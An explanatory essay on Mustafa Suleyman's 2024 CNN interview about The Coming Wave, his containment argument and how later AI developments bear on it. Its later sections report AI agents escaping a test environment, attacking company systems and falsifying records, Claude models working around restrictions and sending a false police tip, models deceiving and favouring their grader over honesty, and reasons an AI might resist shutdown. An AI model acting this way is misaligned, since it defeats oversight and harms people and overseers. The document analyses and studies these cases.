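# Mustafa Suleyman's interview on Fareed Zakaria GPS about The Coming Wave

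## The broadcast, the guest and the book

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He has run Microsoft's consumer AI division since March 2024. In September 2023 he published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the difficulty of keeping control of AI and synthetic biology, which is the design and making of new genetic sequences and organisms that carry them. He later discussed AI with the journalist Fareed Zakaria on *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (Global Public Square), CNN's Sunday programme on world affairs. At the time he was chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up whose first product was a chatbot.

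The interview closed the programme of 7 January 2024, which is transcribed in full in CNN's *The Risk Of The Israel-Hamas War Expanding* (2024). Zakaria presented the programme live from Mumbai and spent most of it on the wars, elections and economic prospects of the coming year. The interview was recorded and took up most of the last twenty minutes of the hour, in two segments separated by a commercial break. At the start of the show, Zakaria told viewers they would hear what Suleyman thought of fears that AI might mean the end of humanity. Neither man mentioned extinction in the interview, though Suleyman conceded that people might one day not be in charge.

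### When it aired

Zakaria devoted a whole programme to AI on 3 September 2023, the month *The Coming Wave* was published, but Suleyman was not among the guests he announced. The guests announced for the special, CNN's *Artificial Intelligence, Its Promise and Peril* (2023), were Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google to speak freely about its risks; the film director James Cameron; and the makers of an AI artwork at the Museum of Modern Art. Suleyman did appear on other American programmes around then. He discussed the regulation of AI with the political scientist Ian Bremmer on PBS (2023) on 16 August, and on 4 September he gave a seven-minute interview to a morning show, CBS Mornings' *Mustafa Suleyman on book "The Coming Wave"* (2023).

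A guest-by-guest list of the year's programmes, epguides' *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, does not show Suleyman as a guest between August and the middle of December. The list omits 27 August, the AI special and the last two Sundays of December. The August gap seems unimportant, because the podcast directory podm8 and CNN's own podcast feed both go straight from the 20 August edition to the AI special, which suggests that no new programme aired in between. The two December Sundays went to specials, one on the road to war in the Middle East and the other, CNN's *Immigration Breakdown* (2023), on migration. The interview therefore very probably first aired on 7 January 2024. It is unclear when it was recorded, since Zakaria said only that he had spoken with Suleyman "recently".

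### The guest

Zakaria described Suleyman as a technology entrepreneur who was a philosopher by training, and Suleyman told him that he had studied philosophy at Oxford and dropped out to start a charity. He had in fact helped to start the charity before he dropped out. Suleyman was born in London in August 1984, the son of a Syrian taxi driver and an English nurse. He was still of school age in August 2001, when he helped Mohammed Mamdani set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service. He left Oxford, where he was reading philosophy and theology, at nineteen. After that he worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, and started a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. Its clients included the United Nations and the Dutch government.

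Suleyman came to AI through Demis Hassabis, his best friend's elder brother. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with the researcher Shane Legg. Suleyman was responsible for products and, once Google owned the company, for applying its research. In 2016 he launched DeepMind Health, which built tools for British hospitals, and led a project that used machine learning to cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. Several of the medical examples he later gave Zakaria, such as kidney injury and blinding eye diseases, are conditions DeepMind worked on in those years.

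In August 2019 DeepMind put Suleyman on leave after employees accused him of bullying, and it hired an outside lawyer to investigate. The company's leadership later told staff that his management style had fallen short of the expected standard. He moved to Google, where he became vice president of AI products and AI policy (The Economic Club of New York, 2023). In January 2022 he left for the venture capital firm Greylock Partners, and two months later he co-founded Inflection AI with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and researcher Karén Simonyan. Inflection raised $225 million in its first funding round.

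Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. In a profile of Suleyman that September, Fast Company Middle East called Pi an emotionally intelligent personal assistant and a different approach to AI from that of competitors such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Suleyman eventually wanted Pi to be a digital "chief of staff" that would organise its user's life, but the 2023 version just chatted, asked questions and offered emotional support. A little over ten weeks after the broadcast, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues, and put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI. He still held that post in 2026.

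Suleyman had just written a book warning the public about a technology he was also selling, which matters for how one hears the interview. When Zakaria asked him about emotional intelligence, he answered by describing his own product.

### The book

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher based in Britain. The title refers to a group of technologies, led by AI and synthetic biology, that they expect to spread together. The book's central term is containment, by which Suleyman means society's ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a powerful technology through a combination of technical, legal and cultural measures. The book presents containment as the essential challenge of the age. Suleyman and Bhaskar are optimistic about the technology itself, and expect the next decade to be the most productive in history, with AI systems operating businesses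 and running core government services.

An opening chapter bears the title "Containment Is Not Possible", and four parts follow:

- "Homo Technologicus" is a history of how earlier inventions spread, and of how seldom anyone managed to hold one back.
- "The Next Wave" describes AI and synthetic biology, with robotics and quantum computing around them, and the incentives that drive their development.
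- "States of Failure" asks what happens to the nation state when such capabilities become cheap and common. It ends in a dilemma between catastrophe from uncontrolled technology and the oppressive surveillance that governments might adopt to prevent it.
- "Through the Wave" begins with a chapter called "Containment Must Be Possible", which reverses the title of the opening one, and then sets out ten steps towards it.

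A viewer who knew only the interview would have had little idea of most of this.

### Three phases of AI

Zakaria opened the first segment by noting that Suleyman's background was unusual for the field, then asked what had drawn him to AI. Suleyman replied that people invent tools to live easier and healthier lives, that this has worked extremely well over the centuries, and that AI is the next such tool. The book also describes a darker side of this history that he left out on air, which is that nobody could hold back the tools that spread so well.

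Zakaria then asked Suleyman to explain generative AI, describing it as a machine's ability to teach itself and to think. Suleyman divided the field into three phases instead of taking up that definition.

The first phase was classification. For about a decade, Suleyman said, researchers had trained deep neural networks (programs made up of many layers of simple numerical units, whose connections adjust as they process examples) to find patterns in data. Such networks can turn speech into text or recognise what is in a photograph. He described the second phase, generation, as the counterpart of classification. Once a system has learned what distinguishes cats, dogs and zebras, a user can ask it for a zebra nobody has ever seen, such as a purple one with bright blue wings.

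The coin is a good image for television, but turning it over takes more work than he let on. A classifier estimates P(label | image), the probability that a given picture shows a zebra. A generator has to do the reverse and produce a picture that fits the label, which means drawing from P(image | label). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(image | label) ∝ P(label | image) × P(image)

The last factor is the probability that a particular arrangement of pixels would occur as a picture at all, which a classifier never has to learn. Most arrangements of pixels are static, and a network trained only to label photographs may confidently label some of that static a zebra. Developers therefore train image generators on a different task, commonly removing noise from pictures step by step, guided by a text description. Suleyman was right, though, that the purple zebra is possible because the system has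 learned "zebra", "purple" and "wings" separately enough to combine them in a way not found in its training data.

He called the third phase interactive AI. A system that can generate something can also show it to a person, take in the response and improve. In time, he said, it would learn to use tools and could, for instance, phone other people on its user's behalf. This phase combined learning from human feedback with acting in the world, and both had already begun. OpenAI had used people's ratings of answers to train ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, and had started to connect it to outside services in March 2023.

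When Suleyman discussed tool use, the conversation turned to travel arrangements. Schmidt had discussed it on the same programme four months earlier, in a very different tone. In that CNN special, he guessed that systems able to learn something new and act on it were perhaps five years away, and immediately turned to what would happen if one of them found a way to get access to weapons.

### The assistant that books the trip

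Zakaria asked whether, if he wanted to go to London in two weeks, he could tell his phone to get him a ticket, book a hotel, reserve a table at a particular restaurant and order three books. "Exactly," said Suleyman, who added that everybody would have a personal assistant to talk to, one that would represent them, teach them and make them better at their jobs. He said it would also help with large decisions, such as whether to move to another city, put elderly parents into a care home or go ahead with a serious operation.

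The two services differ because a traveller can see at once whether the hotel booking is right, while someone who takes the advice about the care home may never know whether it was. That person has to trust that the adviser's judgement is sound and that it puts their interests ahead of those of the company that built it. Zakaria did not press Suleyman on this.

The forecast of what the AI assistant would be able to do has largely come true by late 2026. Anthropic began releasing models that can operate a computer or a web browser in October 2024, and OpenAI did so in January 2025. Those products were meant for errands like Zakaria's. The strongest models now work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is well beyond anything the two men discussed. Schmidt's five-year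 estimate was too cautious, at least for AI's ability to take actions.

"Everybody" is a harder test, because more than a billion people use AI but most of the world still does not. Giving a chatbot a credit card is also a much bigger step than asking it questions. Suleyman gave no date for the assistant, so he has not missed a deadline.

### Empathy as a skill

Zakaria said people had tended to assume that machines would do the analysis and that emotional intelligence would remain human. He asked whether Suleyman was saying that AI could have emotional intelligence as well. Suleyman said yes, and that Inflection had conditioned Pi for it. He said Pi was even-handed and presented both sides of an argument. It also asked good questions, tried to remember what the user had told it before, and often paraphrased the user's words so that the person would feel heard. He concluded that these elements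 of empathy were "quite learnable".

Everything on Suleyman's list is a habit of conversation, which a language model can learn from examples and from people's ratings of its replies. His claim does not require the model to feel anything, and in this narrow form it is hard to dispute. He also made the larger claim that these habits would do people good. He said that not everyone has a supportive parent, partner or friend to help them through difficult times, and that this kind of comfort would be available to hundreds of millions of people over the next few years. He offered no evidence that Pi's users were less lonely or better off, and Zakaria did not ask for any. Zakaria also did not ask whether people might come to rely too heavily on such a companion, which seems the obvious worry when it is always available and belongs to a company.

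Suleyman's prediction about availability came true fairly quickly. General-purpose chatbots now reach more than a billion people and will listen patiently to anyone who wants them to. Pi contributed little to this, because Inflection turned towards business customers after Suleyman left.

### What viewers did not hear

The second segment covered whether people can stay in control of AI and could switch it off, how far to trust systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and what AI may do for medicine. Zakaria introduced it by asking what steps would lead to actual regulation. Suleyman spoke in general terms about audits and the need for limits, but he did not go through the book's ten steps or name any law, regulator or treaty.

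He also left out the dangers of synthetic biology, one of the two technologies at the centre of his book. He came closest in a passing remark about food and synthetic materials, which he counted among the benefits. Regular viewers had already heard about the biological risk from Schmidt, who described in September how a freely available model might help a terrorist build a pathogen that could kill a million people.

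The absence of laws and institutions is the more striking omission, given the date of the broadcast. In the ten weeks before it, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, the British government had held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the European Union's negotiators had agreed on the outline of the AI Act. Suleyman and Zakaria may have recorded the conversation before these events, which would explain why Suleyman didn't mention them.

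## The case for containing AI and synthetic biology, and how reviewers answered it

The history of useful inventions that Suleyman recalled on air is also where *The Coming Wave* begins its case for containment. The argument has four premises:

1. Useful general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, find uses across the whole economy) get cheaper and spread, almost without exception.
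2. AI and synthetic biology are harder to hold back than the technologies that came before them.
3. National rivalry, profit, open research and personal ambition will keep anyone from calling a halt.
4. Failing to contain these technologies risks catastrophe, controlling them totally means a surveillance state, and giving them up means stagnation.

He concludes that humanity must contain them, although containment looks impossible.

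### What containment means

For Suleyman and Bhaskar, containment includes the power to shut a technology down, so a ban is its most drastic form. Suleyman does not ask for a ban on AI, because he doubts that any country would give up so much power on its own, and he thinks that stopping technological development would endanger a society.

Containment also covers more than alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A model that follows every instruction can still do great harm if the wrong person uses it, and alignment doesn't apply to synthetic biology because DNA has no aims.

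In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) calls ordinary regulation essential but insufficient. He argues that a law does not stop a determined criminal or an accident, and that it leaves in place the open culture of research, the money to be made and governments' strategic reasons for wanting the technology themselves. His example was the European Union's AI Act, then still before the legislature, which some critics said went too far and others said did not go far enough.

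Suleyman does not always use "containment" in the same sense. In that extract he tells readers to think of guardrails rather than a magic box that seals a technology away, except in cases like rogue malware or pathogens. Cars have guardrails such as driving licences and crash standards, but no government could realistically get rid of cars. At the Economic Club of New York in October 2023 he said that most new technologies are contained "by default", and gave aircraft and cars as examples. This is hard to reconcile with his book's argument that containment has rarely worked.

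The two statements are compatible only if containment means limiting harm in one and limiting spread in the other. Societies have often succeeded in limiting a technology's harm, so the book's pessimism looks misplaced if that is what Suleyman means. The pessimism is better founded if he means limiting spread, but then he is asking for something that societies have almost never achieved with a widely useful technology. *Book review*, posted on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, complains that one can only guess what he means by containment from the steps he recommends. That is a little harsh, since the book has a glossary, but his use of the term is confusing.

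### Do useful technologies always spread?

Suleyman says almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes and ploughs to phones and planes, has followed a "seemingly immutable law". People want a useful thing, so producers find cheaper ways to make it, which brings in more users and more producers. Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for the US Air Force's Air University, notes that it counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world in this way. The book's examples of failed resistance include the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing in Arabic. That attempt may have failed, but only slowly, since Ottoman Muslims did not set up a press of their own in Istanbul until the 1720s, more than two and a half centuries after Gutenberg.

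The list of 24 general-purpose technologies is also a biased sample. A technology gets on such a list by having spread everywhere, so the list can hardly include one that people held back. It shows that successful technologies spread, but Suleyman needs evidence that technologies in general do.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. Suleyman told the Economic Club that the knowledge needed to build a bomb is widely available, but that other factors have kept the number of nuclear states small. A weapons programme costs a great deal and needs huge installations that outsiders can observe. Uranium-235 is scarce and hard to handle. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also left a lasting taboo. Restraint was easier in other cases too. Governments could ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed,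 and chemical weapons offered armies limited benefits and many drawbacks.

These explanations are persuasive, but they make the law conditional. People can hold back a technology when it is expensive, easy to detect, replaceable or not very useful. So whether they can hold back AI and synthetic biology depends on what those technologies are like, and the long history of ploughs and printing presses does not settle the question.

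### Four features

The book names four features that make the coming wave hard to contain:

- **Asymmetry** means that a small group can do damage out of all proportion to its size, as a swarm of cheap drones might against a conventional army.
- **Hyper-evolution** means that the technologies improve so quickly that a rule written for one generation fits the next one badly, especially once the work has moved from physical materials into software.
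- **Omni-use** means that the same tool serves a great many purposes, so that restrictions aimed at harmful users also hit everyone else.
- **Autonomy** means that the systems can increasingly act without a person directing them.

A nuclear weapon has at most the first of these, since a single bomb can destroy a city but only states have been able to build one.

Autonomy mattered least to Suleyman's own thinking in 2023. That September he told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that the near-term danger was people misusing AI, and that the danger of AI systems acting against human control was about a decade away. He worried first about "the proliferation of power", and in particular about future models that anyone could download, which he expected to trail the best models by two or three years. If anything, he worried too little about this, because the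 gap had shrunk to some months by late 2026.

The features fit synthetic biology less well. A copied AI model runs the same way on any suitable computer, but a copied laboratory procedure still needs equipment, living material and a skilled person to carry it out. Suleyman concedes that few people in the world have the skills to staff a synthetic biology start-up, and he notes that AI depends on specialised chips that few firms can make. He thinks both facts help containment in the near term.

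### Could anyone stop?

Suleyman's third premise is that governments fear falling behind their rivals, companies expect enormous profits, and scientists build their reputations by publishing. The book also lists ego as a motive. Suleyman therefore expects many states and private groups to keep developing these technologies whatever regulators do.

This comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and societies can only adapt. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt posted by the book's publisher, Suleyman (2025) rejects that conclusion. He writes that inventors soon lose control of what people do with their inventions, but that decisions made at the source "can still shape outcomes". This reply is rather thin because it does not explain which decisions could survive the incentives he has just described.

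Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025) give a better answer in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. They think Suleyman is right about the problem but wrong to rely on the nation state. They argue that states compete because of how people have organised the world, and that people could choose détente instead. Containment would then have to be international, and states would have to give up some sovereignty.

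Elementary game theory shows why two countries may race even if both would prefer that neither did. Racing gives a country the lead if the other holds back and keeps it from falling behind if the other races, so each races whatever the other does. Suleyman is right that such countries will not stop *unilaterally*, which is the word he uses, but this does not mean they could not stop together under an agreement that each could check. Whether governments can build one is a hard practical question, but "inevitable" is too strong a word for the outcome.

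The same reasoning applies to Suleyman himself. 80,000 Hours asked whether Inflection, which was building one of the world's largest supercomputers, was speeding up the race he wanted to slow. He replied that staying out would not make others less likely to build the models, and that taking part let him push for safety. He also thought training a larger chatbot was not dangerous in itself. His first point may well be true of any one company. But every company in the race can give the same answer, and if they all act on it, none of them will slow down.

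### The dilemma and the narrow path

The fourth premise is the book's dilemma between catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a crippling cyberattack, and mass surveillance to prevent it. Giving up the technologies would not resolve the dilemma, because Suleyman believes stagnant societies tend to collapse and the world needs the new tools to deal with problems such as climate change and ageing populations. His "narrow path" is a balance between openness and control that avoids both catastrophe and oppression. He thinks it gets harder to follow as the technologies become cheaper and more powerful.

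The claim about stagnation seems the weakest part. It might apply to a country that gave up new technology altogether, but hardly anyone proposes that. A country could forbid a few dangerous lines of research and keep developing other technologies.

How likely is the catastrophe? In one passage Suleyman says the probability of each disaster may be small, and in another that "sooner or later" powerful technology leads to catastrophe or dystopia. Both can be true if the risk recurs. With a chance *p* of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is

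1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1 per cent a year, that comes to about 40 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a century. The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, and Suleyman and his critics disagree mainly about how it will change. He expects the risk to grow as access widens. Worley, who thinks the book overstates the threat, complains that it dwells on the worst case and neglects the possibility that people will adapt step by step. If defences improved fast enough to halve the risk every decade, an initial 1 per cent a year would add up to less than 20 per cent over any length of time. The book gives no figures that would show which expectation is right.

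The LessWrong reviewer complains instead that Suleyman is mostly vague about what failure would look like. Suleyman writes of an existential threat to nation states and, much later, to the species, in a tone the reviewer found calmer than either phrase would suggest. The collapse of governments and the death of everyone could justify very different sacrifices.

Suleyman expects some readers to find him too gloomy. He describes "pessimism aversion", a tendency, strongest among the powerful, to avoid thinking about frightening possibilities. As an example, he recalls giving technology executives a talk about job losses and misuse and getting blank stares. He may be right about the executives, but people who dislike a conclusion can still have good reasons to reject it, so describing their feelings does not answer Worley.

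### From "necessary" to "possible"

"Containment is not, on the face of it, possible," Suleyman writes at the end of the opening chapter, and adds that for everyone's sake it must be. This is not logical, because needing containment does not make it possible. If a good future requires containment, and containment is impossible, then a good future is impossible too.

The sentence makes more sense as a statement of resolve. "On the face of it" allows that the obstacles may be political and removable, and Suleyman says he wants nothing more than to be wrong about how hard containment is. Containment also comes in degrees, so a measure that delays a dangerous capability by five years, or keeps it from most of the people who would abuse it, is worth having even if it eventually fails. But the slogan doesn't show that containment is possible to any useful degree, which would require examining measures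 that might work. BookBrowse, a website for readers, admired the book but found that its refrain left the reader "less than sanguine". Worley called most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable", though he welcomed them as a start to the discussion.

### Synthetic biology as a test

Synthetic biology is the best place to check the argument, because Suleyman makes fairly definite claims about it and researchers have since tested one of them.

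Suleyman's worry dates from a university seminar shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, where a professor showed how fast the price of DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order, was falling. The professor argued that someone with graduate training in biology, or just an enthusiasm for learning online, might soon make a pathogen worse than any in nature, and that one person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. Suleyman recalls that nobody in the room wanted to believe it. At the Economic Club he put the price of a synthesiser at about $20,000 and expected it to fall roughly tenfold within five years. He said AI would increase the danger by acting as a "coach" for people without the training. Even if only one person in 100 million wanted to start a pandemic, he said, that person would eventually be able to afford the technology.

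One can write the argument as a product:

capable attackers = population × share who want to attack × share of those who are able

Suleyman's guess implies about 80 would-be attackers among eight billion people. If one in a thousand of them were able, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.08; if one in ten were, it would be eight. Cheap machines and AI advice matter because they could raise the share who are able. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the important question is how much AI adds to what a person could already do. He said much of the relevant knowledge was already on the web, and he did not think that Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download, had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

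The best public test of this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and had them attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks represented skills with both legitimate and harmful uses. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent assessors judge the results. The few earlier hands-on studies either tested at most ten people or were short.

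About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the other group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. However, the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people. Because so few people finished in either group, a dramatic effect is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

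This result counts against the professor's claim that an attacker needs only motivation. Most of the novices could not complete the tasks even with a capable AI model's help, which suggests that practical skill was a bigger obstacle than information or the price of a machine. Attackers also face other barriers, such as the checks that some suppliers run on DNA orders. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

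For those, the main public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a lower risk threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with making novel ones. During 2026 it treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the lower threshold and judged that it had not crossed the higher. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, though it was uncertain.

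In September Anthropic released its next model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biological tasks, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic again found that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which concerns whether AI could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to make a novel weapon. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence, noted how much this finding depended on labour-intensive tests.

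A company that wants to sell a model is not an ideal judge of its dangers, but these admissions are more credible because they are uncomfortable for it to publish. Suleyman stressed the danger of a lone amateur with a machine in the garage, while the clearest warning from 2026 is about organised groups that already have money and skills. Such groups are fewer than lone amateurs and probably easier to watch. Suleyman's general worry about AI and biology has held up better than his account of who the attacker would be.

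### How the book was received

These reviewers were judging the book, not the CNN interview. The Financial Times and Schroders shortlisted *The Coming Wave* for their 2023 Business Book of the Year award, which went to Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong*. Susanna Winter (2024), a law librarian reviewing it for her profession's journal, recalled that it had made a big impact and that the national press had covered it widely. She recommended it as a clear and provocative overview. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly called it a "shrewd debut". India's Deccan Herald compared Suleyman's fear of a technological tsunami with the Luddites' protests, observing that the machines they opposed had brought real hardship and, later, higher living standards.

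The book changed the mind of a reviewer for the blog Popular Science Books, who had doubted that AI posed an existential threat and found Suleyman's account "far scarier" because he knew the subject from the inside. The LessWrong reviewer guessed that perhaps 2 per cent of readers would change their minds, and gave the book four stars mainly because a reputable insider was trying to persuade the public that big changes were close. The same reviewer thought nearly all the book's value was in its first half and told readers to feel free to skip the second, which includes the whole plan for containment.

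Worley found the book repetitive and thought it said too little about synthetic biology, one of its central subjects. Worley also predicted that it was unlikely to find many readers outside technology circles, though it had already been a bestseller in Britain and the United States. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs credited Suleyman with an innovator's "can-do spirit" and thought his ten steps could help make containment possible.

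## Whether people can stay in charge: the claims made on air

Suleyman's first words in the second segment of CNN's transcript are "How do we stay in charge?" He conceded that "in the limit", once AI systems become capable enough, people may not stay in charge. He therefore did not want such systems to have autonomy or rights, or to become "new digital citizens" in everyday society.

His objection to autonomy is hard to reconcile with the assistant he had promised viewers a few minutes earlier. An assistant that books flights and phones strangers has to make some decisions by itself, because asking permission at every step would save little time. Suleyman presumably meant that an AI system should act only within limits that people set and can withdraw. That is sensible, but competition discourages it, because a firm that lets its agents run all night will usually get more done than one whose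 staff approve each step.

Suleyman told viewers only that people would not want machines to have rights. That does not settle whether a machine could deserve them, since people have often refused rights to others who deserved them. He gave fuller reasons in 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic.

### The off switch

Zakaria asked whether people could always shut AI down. Suleyman believed they could, if researchers, governments and developers made it a priority. He said societies had already contained nuclear power, stopped planes from constantly crashing, and regulated cars with driving lessons, airbags and traffic lights.

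These examples show that patient engineering and regulation can make dangerous machines much safer, but they are weaker evidence for the value of off switches. A pilot cannot make an aircraft safe by switching it off in mid-air, and road crashes still kill more than a million people a year even though every car has an off switch.

Control rods can switch off a nuclear reactor by stopping the chain reaction within seconds. At Fukushima in March 2011, they shut down the running reactors when the earthquake struck. But the fuel went on producing heat, the tsunami knocked out the cooling, and three cores melted. AI could present a similar problem if hospitals and banks came to depend on a model, because switching it off might do so much damage that nobody would be willing to do it.

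The analogy also fails because a reactor stays in one place, while anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A company can stop running a model in its own data centres, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can also pursue a goal, which may give it a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. The person does know, and will stop the machine if U is negative. Writing E for the average over the possibilities, waiting for the person's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)], and the machine can never do better by deciding alone:

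E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth minus 20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 8, because the person blocks the bad case. The advantage disappears if the machine has no uncertainty about what people want, and it can disappear if the person often judges badly. So some theory supports Suleyman's hope, but developers would have to build that uncertainty into their systems and keep it there through training.

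Someone also has to notice that a system needs stopping. Suleyman has since described a 2026 case in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a test, escaped their closed environment, attacked computer systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and falsified records of what they had done.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which shows that it could still restrict the models. But Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

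### Are bigger models easier to control?

Suleyman said the "good news" was that models had become easier to control as they grew. With every tenfold increase in training computation, he said, they made fewer mistakes and followed instructions more closely. The main question was therefore whose instructions they should follow and who would check that they did.

A model can be accurate without being obedient, and it can be obedient in every test without having the aims its developers intended, but he was treating these three properties as one.

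Suleyman was right about accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that models seemed likely to get wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the drop is due to compounding, since a system that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would complete fifty steps without an error about 22 per cent of the time. This calculation understates how well agents would do, because they can catch some of their own mistakes, but it shows why a small error rate matters more when a model acts than when it only answers. The weakest models did far worse on consistency,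 which supports Suleyman's general point.

Size is not the main reason that models follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without that training. By the time of the interview, developers had made their models bigger and also trained them harder to obey, so Suleyman could easily have mistaken an effect of the training for an effect of size.

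New models do not always behave better than earlier ones. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

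The best evidence about models' aims comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards.

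To tell these apart, the researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

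| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the earlier snapshot's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the later one's by 78. The model also increasingly sided with the grader across 14 coding evaluations, though more strongly in some than in others.

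These snapshots had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used. The study also varied the amount of reinforcement learning, not the size of the model. It still undercuts Suleyman's inference, because more training made the model both more capable and more inclined to satisfy its grader over its developers.

### Trusting what nobody understands

Zakaria then brought up a worry that Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt had raised. He said that before the Enlightenment people explained the sunrise by a god's chariot, and that soon they may accept a machine's cancer diagnosis with just as little understanding. Suleyman agreed that the risk was real and that people "have to rest on reason", but added that "we are all behaviorists today". He said that he could not see into Zakaria's mind either, and that people trust one another because they observe each other acting consistently.

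An example from medicine supports his view to some extent. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked.

But people base their trust in each other on more than a record of good conduct. They share a biology and ordinary motives, so they can guess fairly well how a colleague will behave in an emergency they have never seen. Nobody has comparable grounds for guessing how an AI model will behave. Even with these grounds for trust, employers audit the accounts of staff who have never stolen anything.

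Bayes' rule shows where the argument breaks down. Suppose a model either has the intended aims or merely wants to please its grader. After some observed behaviour,

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | intended aims) / P(behaviour | pleasing the grader)

If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so the fraction equals one and even a thousand flawless tests don't change the odds. The tests do show that the model will probably keep behaving well in similar conditions, but they show little about what it will do when no grader is present or the grader is wrong.

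Better tests can help. Højmark and colleagues got informative results by creating a situation in which the two kinds of model would act differently. They also found that some models identified such a set-up as a test and chose the answer they predicted the testers wanted. Judging an AI by its behaviour therefore requires experiments that the model cannot easily detect, which is much harder than watching how a friend behaves. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity in more detail than anyone can examine a friend's, an advantage that Suleyman's behaviourist lacks.

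People can sometimes check an AI's answer without understanding it or taking it on faith. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A reader who cannot follow the proof only has to trust Lean, which is much simpler than the AI that found it. A cancer diagnosis can't be proved this way, so doctors have to check it by biopsy and by following what happens to patients.

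### Diagnosis for next to nothing

Suleyman told Zakaria that AI could already detect disease at human level "across the board", both in reading chest X-rays and mammograms and in identifying sepsis, kidney injury and eye disease. He said that within a decade a world-class diagnosis would be essentially free, and that this would transform health care for billions of people.

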